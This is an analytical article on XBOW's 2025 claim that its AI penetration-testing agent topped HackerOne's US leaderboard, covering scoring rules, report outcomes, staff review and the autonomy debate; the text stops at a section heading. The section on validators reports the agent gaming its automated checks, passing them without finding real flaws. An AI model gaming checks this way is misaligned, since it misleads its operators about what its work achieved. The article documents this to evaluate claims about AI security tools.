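# XBOW's 2025 claim that its AI was the top US hacker on HackerOne

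## What XBOW announced in June 2025

On 24 June 2025 XBOW, a start-up that sells automated security testing, announced that its software, also called XBOW, had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. The software attacks web applications using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and it competed on HackerOne with thousands of human researchers. On social media XBOW said more bluntly that the top hacker in the United States was an AI. People arguing about how well AI can break into computer systems took up the claim in that form.

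### Penetration tests, bug bounties and HackerOne

A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its flaws. IEEE's overview *Penetration Testing* divides the work into five phases. The testers agree the scope and gather information about the target, map its exposed parts with scanning tools, try to exploit the weaknesses they find, establish how much an intruder could do from there, and write a report with evidence and recommended repairs. A pentest goes further than a vulnerability scan, which only lists known weaknesses, because the tester has to show that one weakness, or several in a chain, would let an attacker do serious harm, such as extracting sensitive data. XBOW tried its system first in white-box conditions, where the client provides source code and documentation, and then in black-box conditions, where the tester gets only the identity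 of the target and works from outside.

A bug bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. The organisation publishes a scale of rewards and a scope, which lists the systems outsiders may test. According to HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP*, researchers report a flaw's severity, technical details and impact, and the organisation pays once its developers have confirmed the flaw. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is a channel for reporting flaws that pays nothing. Matthews, in *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, compares bounty programmes to professional work and VDPs to volunteer work. An organisation with both often opens all its web domains to the VDP but only certain applications to the bounty programme. VDPs therefore offer more targets, and they attract fewer skilled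 hunters because they pay nothing. Either kind of programme can be public or invitation-only.

HackerOne, a San Francisco company founded in 2012, hosts programmes of both kinds. A report there starts as new, according to HackerOne's *Report States*. If the customer uses HackerOne's checking service, HackerOne's staff look at the report before passing it to the customer for review. The report becomes triaged once the flaw is confirmed but not yet fixed, and resolved once it is fixed, sometimes after the researcher has tested the repair. Many reports don't get that far. The customer closes a report as a duplicate if it already knew of the flaw, as informative if the information is valid but needs no fix, as not applicable if the report does not demonstrate a reproducible security problem, and as spam if it describes no legitimate vulnerability. Customers occasionally reclassify a triaged report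 as duplicate or informative. The outcome can raise or lower the researcher's reputation, or leave it unchanged. Reputation is HackerOne's points total, and XBOW ranked first by that measure.

### The company and its 2024 test

XBOW's founder and chief executive, Oege de Moor, was a professor of computer science at Oxford before he started Semmle, which made a tool for finding flaws in source code. After GitHub bought Semmle, he created Copilot there, an AI assistant for programmers. He founded XBOW in January 2024, according to XBOW (2026). In *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, an interview with his investor Sequoia Capital, he explained the commercial case: a typical penetration test costs around $18,000, so companies order one or two a year even though their software changes constantly. Nico Waisman, a security researcher from Semmle and former chief information security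 officer of the ride-hailing company Lyft, joined at the start as head of security and wrote the main posts about HackerOne. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an associate professor at New York University, worked on the AI. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* wrongly describes him as leading XBOW, but it quotes his advice "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

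The claim that XBOW's software was as good as an expert predates the HackerOne announcement by ten months. The company first tested the system on public training exercises from PortSwigger and PentesterLab, and it solved 75% of them. De Moor told Sequoia Capital that he distrusted this result because the exercises were so well known that the language models had probably been trained on their solutions, and the system might just be repeating them. XBOW therefore paid pentesting firms to write new ones. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, explained that the firms received a list of vulnerability classes to cover and designed everything else themselves. This seems inconsistent with the company's website, which credited the design to XBOW's own security experts. The firms produced 104 challenges, each with a hidden "flag", a piece of secret data that a solver obtains by exploiting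 the flaw, which makes it clear whether an attempt succeeded.

Five professional pentesters (one principal, one staff, two senior and one junior) then had 40 hours to solve as many of the 104 challenges as they could. De Moor (2024) published the results on 5 August 2024 in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*. The system, working without human intervention, solved 85% of the challenges in 28 minutes. Federico Muttis, the principal pentester, who had more than 20 years' experience, also solved 85%, and the staff pentester solved 59%. Together, the five people solved 87.5%, or 91 challenges, about three more than the system. The system beat every human on the easy and medium challenges but came second to Muttis on the hardest, which de Moor put down to the creativity and grasp of context that hard problems require.

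This was a strong result for 2024, though a narrower one than the title of the post suggests. The "top human pentester" was one man. The humans were allowed 40 hours, which De Moor described as the time they "needed", and he gave no figures for how long Muttis spent on the challenges he solved. Every challenge was also built to contain a flaw, and a live website may not have one. De Moor pointed out that the experiment took place "in a controlled setting" and promised results on real applications next. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia Capital, one of his investors, was less careful and told him in the interview that XBOW now matched "the world's best hackers".

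In November 2024 Waisman released the challenges so that others could test their own tools on them. In the same post he complained about the "inflated claims" he had seen as a buyer of security products, and he asked for "absolutely rigorous evaluation of all the claims" that sellers of AI security tools make. XBOW's announcement the following summer can fairly be held to that standard.

### From open-source code to live systems

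XBOW next tested the system on real software with publicly available code. One of the first cases it described, also in November 2024, involved Scoold, a question-and-answer program that companies such as Cisco and IBM use. XBOW's staff gave the system the application's compiled code and a one-line description, told it to find a way to read any file on the server, and planted a secret file there as proof of success. The system unpacked the code and found a web address for changing the site's configuration, which required authentication. It wrote a script that tried many variants of the address, and one containing a semicolon bypassed the authentication. The system then submitted a configuration that included the secret file, and the resulting error message showed the file's contents. The flaw, which nobody had planted, was critical. It was added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities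 as CVE-2024-50334, and Scoold's developers patched it.

That went well beyond the 104 challenges, but people had still chosen the goal and supplied the code. According to *The Road to Top 1*, the XBOW post in which Waisman later announced the ranking, the security community wanted to know how the system would do in black-box tests of production environments. HackerOne offered such tests. A tester there normally sees only the running system, which may be brand new or 30 years old, and the organisation that owns the system decides whether a reported flaw is real. The HackerOne results probably deserve to be taken more seriously than the 2024 test mainly because XBOW neither commissioned the targets nor judged its own reports.

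### The wording of 24 June

XBOW made the claim in three places on the same day. In his blog post, Waisman wrote that, for the first time, an autonomous penetration tester had "reached the top spot on the US leaderboard". He limited the claim to one country and one platform but did not specify in that sentence what period the ranking covered or what it measured. Later in the post, he called the system "fully autonomous" and wrote that it "requires no human input". After that, he mentioned that XBOW's security team had reviewed the findings before submitting them.

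XBOW's social-media post, which TechSpot reproduced, announced that "the #1 hacker in the US is an AI". That wording changes the meaning by omitting HackerOne, whose US leaderboard ranks only those who choose to look for flaws and report them through the platform. It does not cover pentesters who work only for private clients, or criminals and intelligence officers.

The third text, *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* (de Moor, 2025), announced that XBOW's product was now on general sale and that the company had raised $75 million in a round led by the investment firm Altimeter, bringing its total funding to $117 million. "Our AI now rivals and surpasses top-tier human hackers," de Moor wrote, citing as evidence the HackerOne rank, which he said XBOW had reached by "outperforming every human participant". This doesn't make the ranking false, but the broadest of the three statements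 came from a chief executive who was promoting a product and announcing new funding.

HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed a more modest claim, telling Bloomberg that this was the first time a company's AI product had topped the US leaderboard by reputation, according to TelecomLive's *AI tool Xbow is one of America's best hackers*, which reposts the opening of the Bloomberg story. This is the best-supported version of the claim because it comes from the company that keeps the scores and specifies both the board and the measure. Bloomberg's headline, *One of the Best Hackers in the Country is an AI Bot* (2025), also did not call the software the best.

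### How the claim grew

Other outlets dropped the limits within days. Help Net Security's *XBOW's AI reached the top ranks on HackerOne* placed the achievement on the "global leaderboard", where XBOW had not yet claimed first place, and reported that a machine had outperformed all human hackers on the platform for the first time. TechSpot referred simply to the top of the HackerOne leaderboard. Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard*, kept the word "US" but called the result the first documented case in which a machine working by itself had beaten human experts "on a large scale". Slashdot's *XBOW's AI-Powered Pentester Grabs Top Rank on HackerOne*, which quoted the trade publication CSO Online at length, repeated that the system needs no human input and left out the staff review. Al-Sibai was more sceptical, remarking in *AI Seizes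 Top Spot on Leaderboard for White Hat Hackers* that claims of full autonomy often turn out to be more complicated.

XBOW itself made the global claim on 18 August 2025, when Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had reached "#1 globally in Q2". He said the company's original question, whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, had been "decisively answered". XBOW would therefore stop trying to climb the leaderboard. It would still use HackerOne to try out experimental capabilities, but would focus mainly on testing customers' software before release. He also assured pentesters that XBOW was not meant to replace them and would free them to work on less routine flaws.

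XBOW may have had a simpler, financial reason to stop. De Moor had told a reporter for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the bounties brought in less than the system cost to run. Either way, XBOW declared the matter settled based on a few months' competition, and by no longer competing it gave up the chance to show that its lead would last.

Later accounts of the ranking continued to omit qualifications. In early November, Waisman (2025) wrote in *From HackerOne's leaderboard to the NYSE Floor* that the ranking had proved that "an AI could think and act like an expert hacker". Later that month, an XBOW press release (2025) placed the system at the top of the global leaderboard "in June 2025", combining the US claim of June with the global claim of August. In March 2026, de Moor cited the top of "the HackerOne leaderboard", with no country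 or quarter, when announcing another $120 million of investment at a valuation of more than $1 billion. By late 2026, XBOW's home page advertised a system that had "ranked #1 on HackerOne above every human researcher", again without a date.

### Four separate claims

There are four things to judge in the statement "the top US hacker is an AI," and good evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

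One is that XBOW ranked first. Prins confirmed this for the US board, so the open question is what a high reputation total measures.

Another claim is that the system worked autonomously. Whether it did depends on who chose the targets, who checked the findings and who improved the software between attempts, which a leaderboard doesn't show.

The claim that XBOW was better than human hackers relied on a leaderboard that compared a company's product, backed by staff and venture capital, mostly with individuals. HackerOne later separated companies from individuals in its rankings because, as Prins told CyberScoop, "It's a company, it's not just one person."

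The broadest claim is that the ranking shows what AI can do in an attack. Bounty hunters, however, work with permission, can pick whichever of many thousands of targets prove vulnerable, and can stop once they have proved that a flaw exists. An intruder who wants one particular company's data can't switch to an easier target and must keep going after first getting in, although many criminals will also settle for any target they can break into.

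## What the leaderboard counts, and XBOW's numbers

A HackerOne user starts with 100 reputation points, then gains or loses points depending on how organisations judge each report. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a user earns 7 points when an organisation accepts a report as triaged, but loses them if the organisation later closes it as anything other than resolved. Informative reports earn nothing. The user loses 5 points for a report closed as not applicable and 10 for spam. A duplicate earns the user 2 points if the organisation had not yet fixed or published the original flaw, but the user loses 5 if the original report was already public or was itself not applicable.

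A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the average bounty in the same programme. The comparison uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely the programme's bounties vary. A bounty at least one standard deviation above the average earns 50 points, and any other above-average bounty earns 25. A bounty at the average, or up to one standard deviation below it, earns 15, and anything smaller earns 10. For example, if a programme pays $1,000 on average with a standard deviation of $600, a $1,600 bounty earns 50 points. The same bounty might earn only 10 at a company that usually pays around $10,000.

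Reputation is therefore a poor guide to a hacker's earnings. It is also a poor guide to severity in programmes that pay nothing, where a critical flaw earns the same 7 points as a trivial one. According to TelecomLive, Prins told Bloomberg that reputation measures how many vulnerabilities a user has found and how important each one is. But under the published rules, importance affects the score only through the bounty.

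These are HackerOne's current rules, but an older copy of *Reputation* lists the same points for each outcome and bounty size, so the same points very likely applied in mid-2025. How VDP reports counted is less clear. Under the current rules, the points apply to bounty and Challenge programmes, and reports to "Essential VDPs" earn no reputation, but the rules don't specify what happens at other VDPs. However, HackerOne also publishes reputation rankings for VDPs alone, which would make no sense if VDP reports earned nothing, so XBOW probably got the usual 7 points for most of the reports that VDPs accepted.

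### The board that XBOW topped

XBOW's June claim was about the country board. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, this board ranks users by reputation gained and lists only those who have chosen a country in their profile settings. Visitors can pick the period and limit the ranking to bounty programmes or to VDPs. A HackerOne sign-up brochure (2024) links to the US board for the last quarter of 2024 with the bounty filter on, so these options existed before XBOW's campaign.

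A reader on the programming forum Hacker News found XBOW at the top of the US board for the second quarter of 2025, which had six days left when XBOW made its claim. "The top hacker in the US" therefore meant the user who had gained the most reputation since 1 April among those who had listed themselves as American.

Waisman made the later global claim in August, writing that XBOW had reached first place "last week", but the quarter it covered had ended on 30 June. He didn't explain the gap. Organisations' late decisions on reports may have changed the totals after the quarter closed.

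XBOW's style of work would have counted for less on another HackerOne ranking, the 90-day leaderboard, which uses two averages defined in HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*. Signal is a user's average reputation per report, from -10 to 7, and measures how often the reports are valid. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50, and measures severity. Some organisations use Signal to decide whose reports they will read. The Node.js software project now requires a Signal of at least 1.0 because it was receiving so many poor reports, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*.

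According to HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard*, a user's score is their reputation multiplied by their Signal percentile and their Impact percentile. A hacker who gains 3,000 reputation points in 90 days and is at the 90th percentile for Signal but the 40th for Impact would score 3,000 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 1,080. A rival with half as many points who is at the 90th percentile for both would score 1,215 and rank higher, although the first hacker would be far ahead on the country board.

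### What happened to XBOW's reports

XBOW deserves credit for publishing the outcomes of its reports, including the unsuccessful ones. It said it had submitted "nearly 1,060" reports, but the outcomes it listed add up to 1,044, so up to 16 are missing.

| State of the report in June 2025 | Reports | Share of 1,044 | Reputation for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% | +7 |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% | +7, provisionally |
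| New | 33 | 3% | none yet |
| Pending the organisation's review | 125 | 12% | none yet |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% | between -5 and +2 |
| Informative | 209 | 20% | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% | -5, or 0 if XBOW withdrew it |

Organisations had accepted 433 reports (those resolved or triaged), which is about 41% of the total, or 49% without the 158 still awaiting a decision. That is high for the platform as a whole. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, last edited in 2015, put the average share of valid reports at 19%, and at Facebook it was below 5%. But that average is ten years older than XBOW's figures, and it includes beginners and people who submit whatever a free scanner produces. The hackers XBOW beat to first place probably did much better than 19%.

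At 7 points each, the 433 accepted reports were worth at most 3,031 points before bounties. Of those points, 2,121 came from triaged reports and were provisional. XBOW wrote that most of the triaged reports had gone to VDPs that acknowledged the flaw but didn't fix it. The duplicates could have added at most 416 points. XBOW lost few points on the not-applicable reports because its staff withdrew most of them, and HackerOne doesn't deduct points for withdrawn reports.

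A user can reach about the same score with dozens of top-tier reports or hundreds of ordinary ones. An unpaid report earns 7 points, while one that wins a top-tier bounty earns 57. Someone with 54 top-tier reports would have 3,078 points, slightly more than XBOW would have earned if none of its 433 accepted reports had won a bounty. This isn't an estimate of XBOW's actual score, because XBOW did win bounties and its list doesn't show how many.

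### Were all the reports confirmed?

XBOW's own counts contradict its statement in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real security issue that called for action. Even if all 208 duplicates count as confirmed, because somebody had already found the same flaw, that makes 641 confirmed reports and leaves 403. Organisations hadn't yet decided on 158 of those. The other 245 ended up as informative or not applicable, which by HackerOne's definitions means that the organisation had nothing to fix.

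XBOW said that many of the informative reports described real flaws that the organisations' policies excluded. Some organisations don't accept reports about other companies' software, even when they run it on their own sites. Others exclude certain classes of flaw, such as cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a site to store a bad copy of a page and serve it to other visitors. Dolan-Gavitt, who posts on Hacker News as "moyix", made the same argument there and said that all the vulnerabilities were real. He added that a researcher can't really avoid duplicates when someone else reports the same flaw at the same time.

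He has a point about duplicates, because they are evidence that the system was finding real flaws. His argument about exclusions is weaker, because reading a programme's rules is part of a bounty hunter's job. One commenter on Hacker News complained that XBOW should have done it better. A working exploit also doesn't prove that the owner has a problem. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives the example of home storage devices whose web software deliberately lets users read any file. An automated check would confirm this as a flaw.

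In its post, XBOW also credited the system with "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", which looks like another exaggeration. In his talk, Dolan-Gavitt counted 174 flaws that XBOW had reported in open-source software and a backlog of about 650 unreported ones. Together with the HackerOne reports, these come to fewer than 1,900.

### How serious the flaws were

XBOW broke down its reports from the 90 days before the announcement by severity: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These 885 reports, almost ten a day, made up more than 80% of all those it had submitted.

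Organisations had accepted only 433 reports in the whole campaign, so the 885 severity ratings include reports that were not accepted. Adding the 158 undecided reports and the 16 missing from XBOW's list brings the number to 607. At least 278 of the ratings must therefore belong to reports that ended as duplicate, informative or not applicable. XBOW attributed the ratings to the programme owners, but according to HackerOne, a customer can still change the severity of a report that is pending review. The published figures don't show how many of the 54 critical reports organisations accepted.

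Even at face value, two-thirds of the ratings are medium or low. This fits what Prins told CyberScoop, which reported that XBOW had solved many bugs but had a "reputation score of around 17". That can't be XBOW's reputation total, since every user starts with 100. It is almost certainly Impact, which CyberScoop had just described as a score between 1 and 50. A hacker would have an Impact of 17 if four in five of their bounties fell in the 15-point tier and the rest in the 25-point tier, so XBOW's typical bounty was probably no better than average for the programme that paid it.

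Prins said some hackers make a living from many small bugs while others look for a few critical ones, and he put XBOW in the first group. He said tools like it "excel in volume" but not yet in their effect on the business. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at the badges on XBOW's HackerOne profile and called the finds "surface material", though she stopped short of calling them rudimentary. De Moor disagreed and promised to publish more complex examples.

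### A company among individuals

According to TechSpot, XBOW's reputation was nearly 25% higher than that of its closest human competitor. XBOW was a company with paid staff and investors, which makes this lead less impressive than it would be for a hacker working alone.

HackerOne soon let visitors view individuals and groups separately on its leaderboards. *Hacking in the Age of AI*, a HackerOne interview with Prins that announced the change, described the two categories as individual researchers and "AI-powered collectives". Prins said HackerOne wanted to show how people achieved their results as well as what they achieved. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne was also responding to complaints about the comparison. Prins didn't think XBOW's use of AI was unusual in itself, because many individual hackers use it too.

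Venture funding meant XBOW could afford to keep hunting at a loss, which an individual who hunts bugs for a living couldn't do for long. De Moor called the system "quite compute intensive and not cheap" to run, although many bounty payments were still to come. Several people on Hacker News wanted to see XBOW's bounty income compared with its computing costs, or with the earnings of the top human hackers. De Moor discussed the first comparison without giving amounts and didn't address the second.

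### Upvotes and unpaid programmes

XBOW's ranking was on HackerOne's country leaderboard, which uses reputation. Some critics dismissed the ranking because they mistakenly believed that this leaderboard counts upvotes. HackerOne has a separate "Most Upvoted" board, which ranks users by the votes their reports receive on the site's activity feed.

The same critics made a better objection, that XBOW reported mostly to programmes that pay nothing (VDPs), where it had little competition. XBOW's figures partly support this. If most of the 303 triaged reports went to VDPs, as XBOW wrote, then VDPs accounted for at least 152 of the 433 accepted reports, or 35%. The true share could be much higher, because XBOW didn't say which kind of programme had resolved the other 130.

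Another Hacker News reader looked up XBOW's results at two large companies. Walt Disney, which pays no bounties, had accepted 22 of the 24 reports it had closed. AT&T, which pays up to $5,000 according to the same discussion, had accepted 3 of 43. One commenter suggested that where bugs earn money, human hackers might already have found the ones XBOW can find. Others thought the difference came from the programmes' rules, because Disney's covers far more websites and AT&T's excludes many more kinds of report. Both explanations are plausible, and two companies are too few to choose between them.

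XBOW did have some competition, so the critics overstated their case when they claimed it had none. One in five of its reports was a duplicate, and many of those must have been flaws that another hacker had reported first. HackerOne also calculates Impact only for users with more than three bounties, so if CyberScoop's figure of 17 is Impact, XBOW had won at least four bounties.

The unpaid reports may have decided who came first. At 7 points each, XBOW's 152 VDP reports would have earned 1,064 points. Its 25% lead over the runner-up equals a fifth of its own score, so those points exceeded the lead if XBOW's total for the quarter was below about 5,300. That is quite possible given its report counts, but the runner-up may have had VDP points too. The US leaderboard with the bounty filter on would settle the question, but XBOW's announcement didn't mention its rank there.

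Bugcrowd, a rival platform, found that giving points for VDP reports led to many abusive duplicates and caused some organisations to pause their VDPs or make them private. In September 2025, HackerOne launched a reward scheme to replace what it called its "reputation-only model" (HackerOne, 2025). The scheme gives 3 points for a low-severity flaw, 15 for a medium one, 25 for a high one and 50 for a critical one. VDP reports earn no points, according to HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*.

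## What the system did and what people did

XBOW's statement that its system "requires no human input" is fairly accurate for one stage of the work, searching a given website for flaws. People prepared the earlier stages, checked the results, and kept changing the software throughout the campaign.

### Choosing targets

HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than a start-up had the resources to attack, so XBOW built extra software on top of its penetration tester to pick the most promising ones. XBOW first had to work out what each programme allowed. Organisations write their scopes and rules for people to read, so XBOW used language models to extract the information and did some of the work by hand. This had "a few hiccups", and one programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow "automatic scanners". HackerOne's Prins later advised organisations,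 in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, to reconsider bans on automated testing and judge reports by their quality.

The software then scored each website based on the technologies it used, whether it had a login form or a protective firewall, how many of its addresses responded, and what it looked like. Large organisations often run many copies of a site, for example to try out changes, and a flaw in one copy is likely to exist in the others. To avoid repeatedly attacking copies of the same site, the software compared the sites' content using SimHash, a technique that gives similar documents similar short codes, and compared screenshots in much the same way.

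All this ran automatically, but XBOW's staff had designed it and decided what made a target interesting. Good targeting probably helped XBOW's ranking a lot, because reputation depends on how many valid reports a hacker submits. XBOW didn't say whether a person approved each target. De Moor told CyberScoop that a user only has to give the system a web address, and might add login details.

### The search

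XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado*, a summary of a podcast with one of the company's researchers, describes a coordinating agent that directs several "solvers", each pursuing one attack objective. A solver reasons about the site, writes its own Python programs and operates a web browser. It can also use an outside server that records any contact from the target, since such contact shows that some kinds of attack have worked. Unlike a conventional scanner, which runs a fixed list of tests, a solver can choose its next step based on the latest results, without human input.

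Computing costs limit how long the system can run. De Moor told CyberScoop that it gets a "time budget" for certain tasks. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, XBOW's engineers see that as a sign that the system needs adjusting, which he called "AI magic".

These adjustments continued during the competition. Waisman wrote that XBOW tried out every new capability on HackerOne and used the results to make the system more accurate. He credited the ranking to "countless hours of work by a small, dedicated team". In February 2025, XBOW told HackerOne that it had reached 11th place in the US, with 65 reports since September (Prins, *Welcome, Hackbots*). Four months later it was first, with more than a thousand reports. Better language models, better engineering and more computing time could all have contributed to the rise, but XBOW has published nothing that shows how much each one mattered.

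### Why a language model's word is not enough

A language model can easily describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist. In his 2025 Black Hat talk, Dolan-Gavitt explained why such false positives can outnumber the real findings, even if the model is usually right. He compared the problem to using a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test detects 99 of them, but it also wrongly flags 9,999 healthy people. Only about 1% of those who test positive are ill. Flaws are rare too, so a model that checks enough websites without flaws will produce mostly false alarms.

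Letting the model run its own tests doesn't solve this. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that appeared to have read a password file on its target, but a misplaced quotation mark had caused it to read the one on its own machine.

XBOW used an automated check, called a validator, to confirm that a suspected flaw was real. The model has to supply evidence, and in the checks Dolan-Gavitt described, ordinary code tests that evidence regardless of how confident the model sounds. One check covers cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in the browser of someone visiting a trusted site. The agent submits a web address, and the validator opens it in a browser without a visible window. The finding passes only if the script produces an agreed message and the page belongs to the expected target. For a suspected flaw in how a site queries its database, the agent supplies two requests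 that should delay the reply by different amounts, and the validator sends both and times the replies.

The most reliable check uses a planted flag, a long random string that an agent can't guess, as in XBOW's 2024 test. Somebody has to put the flag on the target's server, and XBOW couldn't do that to strangers' websites on HackerOne. There it had direct checks for cross-site scripting, cache poisoning and links that wrongly redirect visitors to another site. For several more serious kinds of flaw, such as those that let an attacker run commands on the server, it had to use rougher checks that let through more false positives. Making a check stricter would cause it to miss more real flaws.

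The agent also sometimes passed the check without finding a flaw. In one case, it submitted an address that made the browser run a script directly, without exploiting anything in the target. In another, XBOW had accidentally switched off one of the browser's security rules, which let the agent rewrite the browser's history. Dolan-Gavitt said that "cheating is easier than finding 0day," a term for previously unknown flaws. On HackerOne, XBOW could use only checks that work without the target's cooperation, and these are harder to protect against cheating.

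Some validators use a language model. XBOW mentioned this in its June post but didn't specify which flaws those validators covered, so Dolan-Gavitt's argument for non-AI checks doesn't show that every report was reliably checked. He acknowledged that business logic flaws, which are weaknesses in how a process is meant to work, are hard to check automatically. Flaws that let one user open another's records are also hard to check this way.

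This probably influenced what XBOW found. *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* (2026), an essay by the founder of a competing company, reports that a colleague looked up XBOW's results by category and found that cross-site scripting accounted for 90% of its score. That second-hand figure comes from a rival, but Dolan-Gavitt agreed on Hacker News that there was "a lot" of cross-site scripting, which he put down to how common the flaw is. Cross-site scripting also made up about 52% of the flaws XBOW reported in open-source software. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, gave CyberScoop another reason, saying that tools like XBOW do best on flaws that a program can easily test for and confirm.

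De Moor put the system's false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. That is low for automated security testing, though it falls short of the "Zero False Positives" in the title of Dolan-Gavitt's talk. It is unclear from CyberScoop's account whether de Moor was counting findings before or after validation.

Dolan-Gavitt thought models might eventually check their own findings, and pointed out that Google and OpenAI had just used self-checking to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His warning is already somewhat out of date. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), AI agents at HackerOne were closing clear-cut spam, duplicates and other invalid reports by November 2026. The agents handled nearly half of all reports and were at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple decisions. People still handled the complex reports.

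### The staff review

XBOW's security staff reviewed every finding before submitting it, which the company said was to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. In February 2025, HackerOne announced that "hackbots", its name for AI hacking tools, must not yet operate fully autonomously. Human experts had to "investigate, validate, and confirm" every potential flaw before reporting it. Prins also gave a practical reason for this rule, writing that hackbots lacked the contextual understanding to exploit a flaw from start to finish.

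XBOW had been submitting reports for months before that announcement. It says it reviewed all its findings, which should include the early ones, so either its staff already had another reason to check them or HackerOne had an earlier rule.

Waisman called the review "a unique privilege", a chance to read creative new exploits each morning. He didn't say how long the review took, whether the reviewers repeated each attack themselves, or who wrote the final reports.

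### One flaw from discovery to repair

One of XBOW's best-documented findings on HackerOne was in GlobalProtect, a product from the security company Palo Alto Networks that employees use to connect to their company's network. According to XBOW's account in *Breaking the Shield* (Muñoz, 2025), the system started with the address of a site that appeared to run GlobalProtect and an instruction to look for cross-site scripting. Muñoz didn't specify whether a person or the targeting software had chosen the site and the type of vulnerability.

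The system first examined the login page and found values that looked promising, but it could not control them from outside. It then wrote a program to look for other pages, helped by the language model's existing knowledge of the product. One page returned a short, apparently fixed answer. Muñoz, a security researcher, admitted he would probably have moved on at this point. The system instead tried a long list of plausible inputs, and the page repeated one of them in its reply without making it safe. Several attempts to turn this into a working script failed before one succeeded. The system then looked for the same mistake elsewhere and found it in a second input and on another page.

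After XBOW reported the flaw, Palo Alto Networks released a filter to block the attack. XBOW's staff told the system to test the site again. Within minutes it found a way past the filter, "to the surprise of our entire team", and the staff reported that too.

Palo Alto Networks confirmed the flaw and credited XBOW with finding it. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS* lists software updates that fix it and recommends a newer version of the filter that covers "additional exploit variants". It rates the flaw as low severity, or medium where customers have switched on an optional feature, whereas Muñoz had written of "significant security implications". A victim would have to click a malicious link, and the main danger was that an attacker could use the trusted site to steal passwords.

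If Muñoz's account is accurate, the system did the creative part of this work, including recovering from its own failures. But XBOW chose which finding to publish, and one success doesn't show how much help the system usually needed. *CVE-2025-49493* (Jurado, 2025) describes another flaw, in Akamai's CloudTest, as "autonomously discovered". That phrase seems fair for the GlobalProtect finding. It covers the discovery but not the targeting, the reporting or the decision to test again.

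### The argument over "fully autonomous"

De Moor called XBOW "a completely autonomous system" and said people were mainly involved at the beginning, to choose the target and guide the system, and at the end, to validate its findings. Ellis described it as "autonomous within the scope you set for it". They largely agree about what happened but differ over whether to call the system "completely" autonomous.

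Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a robotics researcher, objected more strongly. His paper *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars into a scale from 0, where a person works without tools, to 5, where a system handles every security task in all conditions. At Level 3, a system can carry out whole attacks in well-defined situations but needs people for unusual cases and for validation. A Level 4 system also proposes repairs and needs very little human help. He placed XBOW at Levels 3 to 4, although a table in the same paper puts any system that requires human approval at Level 3 "at most". The scale isn't ideal here because it measures the range of work a system covers as well as its independence. A system could do a bounty hunter's whole job alone and still miss Level 4, because bounty hunters don't have to repair anything.

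Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops a competing tool called CAI. He presented CAI as an attempt at Level 4, so he had something to gain from lowering expectations of XBOW. But he also called his own tool "semi-autonomous".

One of Mayoral-Vilches's arguments against XBOW's autonomy is that people designed its instructions, built its attack tools and guided its decisions. A Hacker News commenter replied that somebody always has to build the machine, and that XBOW's staff hadn't topped the leaderboard before they had the AI. Mayoral-Vilches answered that the staff were already highly ranked hackers. His argument would rule out autonomy for any machine, since people design and build them all. The engineers' adjustments during the campaign are a better reason to doubt XBOW's autonomy, because those adjustments helped the system with the tasks on which HackerOne was ranking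 it.

He also argued that a person who can veto a decision at any point is part of the system. This seems right as a description of who earned the ranking, because every report HackerOne received had passed through both the software and XBOW's staff.

Mayoral-Vilches concluded from the review that the AI "needed a human safeguard", but this doesn't follow, because HackerOne required the review and XBOW would have had to carry it out even if the system never made a mistake. Similarly, a city might require a safety driver in every self-driving car, but that rule wouldn't show how often the driver had to take the wheel. For the same reason, XBOW can't cite its results as proof that the system would have done equally well without a review.

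Other evidence suggests that the reviewers had some real screening to do. If de Moor's upper figure of 10% applied to every finding that passed validation, the staff would have had to reject nearly 120 false ones to end up with 1,060 real ones. *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* raises the possibility that they were also "actively filtering" for interest, leaving out real but dull findings, but offers no evidence of this. Any such filter was probably fairly loose, because 209 reports ended up as informative and another 36 as not applicable, most of which XBOW's own staff closed after submitting them.

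XBOW could resolve much of this by publishing how many findings its reviewers rejected or changed, and why. A Hacker News commenter asked in June 2025 what share of the findings the staff reviewed were real, and XBOW's published accounts of the campaign don't give the number. If the staff had rejected 20 of 1,080 findings, the review would look like a formality and there would be little reason to doubt XBOW's description of the search. If they had rejected 1,000 of 2,000, or had regularly repaired exploits that didn't work, people would have done much of the judging that the company credited to its AI.

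## What the ranking was taken to show about AI attacks

Some people who repeated XBOW's claim took the ranking as a sign that AI would soon help attackers, and others took it as an example of AI companies exaggerating. Most cared little about HackerOne's points.

### How people used the claim

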